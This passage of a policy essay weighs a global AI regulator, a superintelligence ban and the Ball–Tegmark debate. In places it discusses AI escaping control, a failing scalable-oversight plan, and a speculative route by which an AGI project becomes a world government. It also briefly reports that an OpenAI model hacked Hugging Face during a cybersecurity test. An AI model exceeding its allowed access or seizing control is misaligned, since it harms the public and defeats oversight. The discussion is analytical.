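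The veto weakens the argument that such an agency would become a world tyrant, since it could not coerce the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. But those two might shield their own developers while inspectors disciplined companies in Canada or India. Countries like these would then have more to fear from capture than the United States would.

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) predict that safety agreements will never bind authoritarian states but will give them a chance to weaken international norms. They cite Russia and China's cooperation on authoritarian rules for the internet. The two predictions are compatible because a government can shape rules for others and ignore them at home.

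McBride and Thierer also ask who would decide what counts as "safe" or "fair". They fear that limits on AI capabilities could restrict speech, and that foreigners might press the United States to give up some First Amendment protections. American courts could block some of this, because the accepted rule since the Supreme Court's decision in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) has been that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Commercial pressure is harder for courts to stop, because an American company may follow a foreign speech rule everywhere if selling one version of its product is cheaper. European law already creates this kind of pressure without a global agency.

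### Who could correct the agency?

Capture does less lasting damage when someone can repair or abolish the regulator. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984. American voters can replace members of Congress, and companies can challenge a federal agency in court.

A treaty body would be much harder to correct. Many governments would normally have to agree to change its powers, and international organisations generally have some immunity from lawsuits in national courts. A dissatisfied country could leave, but would then lose its say over rules that might still affect its companies abroad. Voters would have at most indirect influence, through a national government with one seat among many.

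National institutions would keep some control. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, and Congress decides whether to pay for American membership. Powerful countries can also obstruct an organisation from inside. By December 2019, the United States had blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body for so long that too few judges remained to hear new cases. A small country could hardly have done the same, so a global AI agency would probably answer to some governments far more than to others.

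Supporters of an agency reply that most people already have no say over AI. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that private companies hold too much power and that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority. They write that most countries cannot regulate the strongest AI themselves, and that many will import rules and tools that others designed without consulting them.

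US government actions in 2026 support their case. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Customers in other countries lost access because of a government they could not vote out. Weeks later, Fortune reported, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. In a May 2023 essay for the R Street Institute, Thierer had warned that lawmakers would extract "voluntary" concessions from AI companies. The pressure on OpenAI looks much like what he feared, and it came without a dedicated AI agency.

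Chesterman and Hall want the agency to gather evidence, support common standards for testing and reporting incidents, and help governments learn to regulate. They write that it "would not be world government for AI" and would not license every model. Such a body would have few favours to grant, so there would be much less reason to capture it. But it would still depend on AI companies for access and information, and it could still license some models, since the proposal only rules out licensing all of them.

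They would let a coalition of willing countries start the agency without waiting for the United States or China. Neither country could then block the agency at the start, but the agency would have little authority over the companies that worry its supporters most.

### The cost to innovation

Thierer argues on economic grounds that the precautionary principle would keep some products from ever appearing. He expects it to lead to higher prices, fewer jobs and slower progress, because developers learn by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He cites the claim that American regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear technology and advanced aviation. In his 2025 testimony to the House of Representatives about American AI rules, he also quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful".

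A global rule could do more damage than a national one. When one country bans a useful product, people can see what happens in places that allow it, and the ban may start to look foolish. If every country enforces the same ban, no one can make that comparison. This is a good argument for keeping global rules few and narrow.

But common rules can also save companies money. If complying with each of ten countries' rules costs $2 million, the startup in the earlier example has to pay $20 million, twice its revenue, to sell in all of them. One standard that all ten accepted would cost it $2 million. Thierer uses similar reasoning against a patchwork of American state laws. Companies would save this money only if the global standard replaced national rules, and governments might add it on top of them instead.

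The benefits of trial and error also depend on how bad an error could be. Thierer accepts that some uses of AI may need precautionary rules, including pervasive police use of facial recognition and some autonomous weapons. His dispute with supporters of a global regulator is therefore partly about whether the strongest general-purpose models need such rules too.

### A limited role for the UN

Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes a more moderate free-market position. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil (2023) advised Amandeep Gill against creating a single global AI agency. He wrote that governments can agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but they disagree about which AI risks matter most. He preferred to give AI work to existing UN bodies with experience in areas such as human rights, development and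 technical standards.

Nabil's 2023 paper listed arms control among the UN's strengths. That autumn, the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed easily, but it was not binding. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, Israel and Turkey, abstained. Several of the dissenters had advanced militaries. In a revised version of the paper for the Yale Journal of International Affairs, Nabil discussed the vote and advised the UN to concentrate on civilian uses of AI. He also acknowledged that some problems might eventually require new institutions.

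Nabil has since accepted much of what the UN has built. *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* (Nabil, 2025) supported the scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and a small office to coordinate the UN's AI work. Nabil rejected binding, one-size-fits-all rules, which he thought the UN could not enforce. To protect the panel from political influence, he recommended open nominations and selection on merit, warning that governments might otherwise favour scientists with close official ties. He also wanted the panel to publish disagreements, not just the majority's view.

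People outside the free-market movement have reached similar conclusions. Cameron Kerry, a Brookings scholar and former general counsel of the US Commerce Department, and colleagues have argued for a network of institutions rather than a central UN authority. The UN's own advisory body on AI did not recommend a global agency in its final report in September 2024, but it said governments might need a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious.

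Artigas co-chaired the body with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and its members also included executives from Microsoft and OpenAI. Their presence shows how much the UN relied on the industry for expertise, which is consistent with the capture argument. But the body did not recommend a global licence to keep out competitors.

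## Would a ban on superintelligence require a world authority with unchecked power?

Dean Ball argues that a ban on superintelligence would create a world authority with the sole right to build the strongest AI, whatever the ban's supporters intend. Few people have openly proposed such an authority.

He was responding to the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter. In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 32,000 people soon signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

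Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. He gave his reasons on X and then, that November, in a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute. The transcript appears in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball's argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can show that superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them.
2. If the law forbids everyone else to build it, some group needs special permission to do that work.
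3. The ban has to be global, or a country outside it will build superintelligence first.
4. The permitted group would therefore belong to a consortium of governments, which already have armies and police.
5. Such a monopoly is more dangerous than several developers competing with one another.

He told Tegmark that the result would be "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". He doubted that governments would cooperate well enough to create it.

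Ball separately objected that a law with a badly written definition could ban AI systems that are useful and not especially dangerous. He expected that by about 2030 such a system might have solved most open problems in mathematics and might outperform any human at coding and legal reasoning. The usual definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to beat humans at essentially everything, would not cover that system. But a regulator who wants to stop a project before it reaches superintelligence has to set the legal threshold lower, which could ban useful systems too.

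### Can anyone show safety without building?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the statement and drew a comparison with the abolition of slavery. Ball replied that the analogy made some sense, and that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply written that "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the condition that the ban be lifted once someone had proved superintelligence safe, because he could not see how the necessary research would continue during the ban.

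This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement and saw that condition as a concession to people like Ball. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. But Ball's preference is consistent with his argument, because a permanent ban avoids the need for a licensed builder, which a temporary ban would require if only building superintelligence can produce the evidence for lifting it.

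Researchers can produce some of that evidence with weaker systems or by calculation. Tegmark and three MIT graduate students studied a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which people use AI systems to supervise successively stronger ones. They calculated that it would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. But such calculations are better at exposing a bad plan than at showing that a good one will work. Scientists would probably want to test something close to the real system before they reached a consensus, so Ball's first step is largely right.

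The amount of evidence needed depends on the safety standard. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Ball pointed out that aircraft regulators check that components such as turbine blades meet technical standards, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He does not know what the equivalent would be for an AI system that can do almost anything.

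### Who would be allowed to build?

Alexander also challenged Ball's assumption about how governments would carry out a ban, arguing that people can establish that they oppose something before they work out a specific plan. Tegmark made the same argument using child labour, which campaigners wanted to ban before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence is.

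In the debate, Tegmark offered a more specific plan, based on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The law would list harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, without defining superintelligence. Each company would have to persuade independent experts that its system was safe enough. Any developer that met the standard could go ahead, so the plan would not give anyone a monopoly, just as the FDA approves drugs from many competing companies.

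Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. He had the history wrong, and the true story supports his argument better. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market, and nearly all of the roughly 10,000 children it harmed were born in other countries.

Ball fairly pointed out that Tegmark had replaced a ban with a licensing system and had spent little time defending the statement itself. The licensing system also has a gap. A drug company can make and test a new compound in the laboratory before seeking approval to sell it. But Tegmark fears that superintelligence could escape human control during development, so approval would have to come before anyone built it, and someone would still need permission to run the tests.

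A better model for that stage is the high-security biology laboratory, which Tegmark also mentioned. Dozens of these laboratories, in many countries, handle the deadliest pathogens under strict rules, and no single organisation owns them all. Several AI developers could work under similar conditions, but their models would be difficult to contain. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

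Ball also expects any licensing body to expand its mission. He said he would not worry if the nine justices of the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would worry about a panel of union representatives and other interest groups who could reject a useful model because it might eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement that companies make a good quantitative case that their system will not overthrow the US government.

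The two men are therefore closer on policy than the topic of their debate suggests, but they disagree about the danger. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do nothing. If everyone died in Ball's scenario, even his figure would mean about 800,000 expected deaths. That would justify considerable spending on precautions, but not a measure that carried, say, a 1% risk of permanent world tyranny. Ball considers tyranny much more likely than an AI takeover.

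### Does a ban need a world authority?

Mowshowitz accused Ball of offering a false choice between building superintelligence as soon as possible and handing unchecked power to a global organisation. He also asked why anyone who believed those were the only options would choose the one that might kill everybody.

Arms control supports the first of these replies. In the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, without giving any world body an exclusive right to continue testing. Governments could likewise promise not to build superintelligence and let inspectors check large data centres. The inspectors would need access and a way to report violations, but not a superintelligence of their own. The monopoly Ball describes would arise only if governments also created a joint project to do the forbidden research.

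An agreement could also begin with far fewer countries than Ball's argument assumes. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes the suggestion that the United States and China would be enough to start with, since many other countries would follow. This is plausible while the strongest AI needs enormous data centres. Tegmark thinks China's leaders would cooperate out of self-interest, because they would not let a company build something that could overthrow them.

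Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on what to discuss. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the two governments to use a meeting planned for September 2026 to gain time for work on controlling AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objected that this treated a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms-control negotiation. Another analyst, Paul Triolo, hoped for a way to manage crises.

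Supporters of a long ban acknowledge some of the danger that Ball describes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* admits that its draft treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but maintains that the present course creates more. It also accepts that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI and could leak sensitive information.

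Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, tried to address this problem. Their 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But somebody would have to enforce the delay for 14 years, and in that time a temporary authority could become permanent.

### Could the winner of the race become a world government?

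Ball's last step assumes that competition between developers keeps power divided. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could become a world government without anyone setting one up.

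In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI so quickly that the leading project would reach superintelligence well before its competitors. If its systems obeyed instructions, whoever ran the project would control them. That group might then automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and whether the leading project can manage without outside suppliers.

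Forethought partly agrees with Ball about which project would be hardest to stop. A private company is least likely to become a world government, because its home country's government has far more force and can take it over. A government project lacks that check, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. A consortium of governments would be even harder to restrain, since it might control the entire chip supply chain and would face fewer opponents.

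Yet Forethought prefers a consortium if a world government is a serious possibility. A company's AI might obey only its chief executive, who could then become a dictator. In a consortium, each government could resist if another became authoritarian. Forethought suggests limiting membership to democracies, giving each a fixed share of the votes, and making the arrangement expire after some years, as the first agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Non-member countries would receive large benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty. Forethought considers only what the world-government scenario makes more desirable and leaves other considerations aside.

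Whether competition protects liberty therefore depends on how close the race is. If progress is gradual and several developers stay within a few months of one another, each limits what the others can do, and Ball has the better argument. But if one developer pulls far ahead during an intelligence explosion, competition produces the kind of monopoly he wants to prevent, one that voters had no part in designing.

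### What Ball supports instead

In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, published by 80,000 Hours, Ball put the chance of superintelligence arriving within 20 years at 80 to 90%. He thinks it could be much less dangerous than Tegmark expects, and he fears that governments will respond to it with bad rules that they cannot later undo, locking society into a poor arrangement.

Ball's main example of this is the FDA, which requires companies to test drugs on large groups. He traces this system to an industrial-era assumption that a disease works much the same way in everyone. Scientists now know that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's and may need a personalised treatment, but a whole industry depends on the old system of trials. Ball thinks an AI regulator would lock in today's guesses about AI in the same way. He also believes licensing makes the outcome he fears most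 more likely, in which a small ruling group controls the means of violence, with a protected middle class below it and a large underclass that has little say over anything.

He would rather rely first on the courts, which can make companies pay for harm they cause through recklessness or gross negligence. He admits lawsuits do not work for the worst disasters. If an AI model helped somebody start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most victims uncompensated. For such cases he prefers controls on physical bottlenecks, such as requiring makers of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

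Ball also supports transparency laws. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but he backed its successor, SB 53, a year later after new reasoning models impressed him. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. In February 2026, Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* criticized this law and a similar one in New York because nobody checks whether companies follow their own plans. He compared these laws to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors.

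His remedy is private governance, in which independent organisations overseen by federal agencies would verify AI companies' safety claims. Insurers could refuse to cover a company that failed. He estimated that financial audits cost listed companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, so AI verification might be affordable too. He warned that the industry could capture the verifiers, or that the checks could become a formality. He disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance startup, which could profit from such a system.

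Timing is a problem for this approach. Ball told Tegmark that general safety standards for AI would emerge gradually over a decade or more. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, and Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." That delay is acceptable only if the first superintelligence is fairly safe, or if companies notice the danger themselves. Ball expected companies to notice, and he did not think OpenAI or its main competitors would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government.

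### How Ball's position has changed

In the February essay, Ball still opposed mandatory safety standards "at this time" because he doubted that officials could design good ones, though he treated an intelligence explosion as a real possibility. In June he announced that he was leaving the Foundation for American Innovation to join OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. That month he also criticised government limits on who may use new models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that AI companies have only a few months after each release to recover their costs, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved customers.

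In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Fortune reported that more than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories want governments to be able to arrange a slowdown, but the letter does not call for one now or propose a regulator.

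Ball said that failing to plan for this would be "negligent". He had in mind a temporary slowdown, during which progress would still be much faster than it was at the time. Mowshowitz welcomed his support but thought he still underestimated superintelligence. Ball believed "moderate prudence" would probably be enough, and Mowshowitz replied that it would not be if AI became much more capable than Ball expected.

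Samuel Hammond, who worked with Ball at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed a more specific version in which American AI companies would form a consortium with a narrow exemption from antitrust law. They would share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and follow an agreed procedure for delays. Hammond would address China later. His plan involves no world authority, but it would allow the largest companies to coordinate, which critics of regulatory capture fear.

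Ball remains concerned about concentrated power. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published in August, Ball (2026) called it the largest long-run risk from AI. He wrote that governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and that AI could let them rule without that cooperation. This strengthens his case against a government monopoly, because a consortium with superintelligence would no longer depend on its citizens. But he also wrote that a small category of serious risks requires collective action, which should be "as narrow and modest as possible".

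In September, Ball went further. He suggested in an interview, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (Berruezo, 2026), slowing advances in AI's intelligence for six to twelve months while researchers worked on making models easier to monitor. He said companies were finding it harder to guarantee what a newly trained model would do. Both this and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a model OpenAI had not released, weaken his earlier confidence that companies would recognise a dangerous model and hold it back. He still warned that a badly designed power to slow AI could become a "hugely tyrannical power grab". Speaking as a private citizen, he added that an arms race "benefits nobody".

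Ball has therefore moved towards international coordination but still opposes a powerful central authority. His employer has an interest in how any slowdown works, but his worry about tyranny predates the job. A fixed-term slowdown also avoids his main objection to the 2025 statement, because nobody has to prove that superintelligence is safe before faster development resumes. But if models were still hard to monitor after twelve months, governments would have to either resume anyway or extend the slowdown, and each extension would make the authority in charge more permanent.
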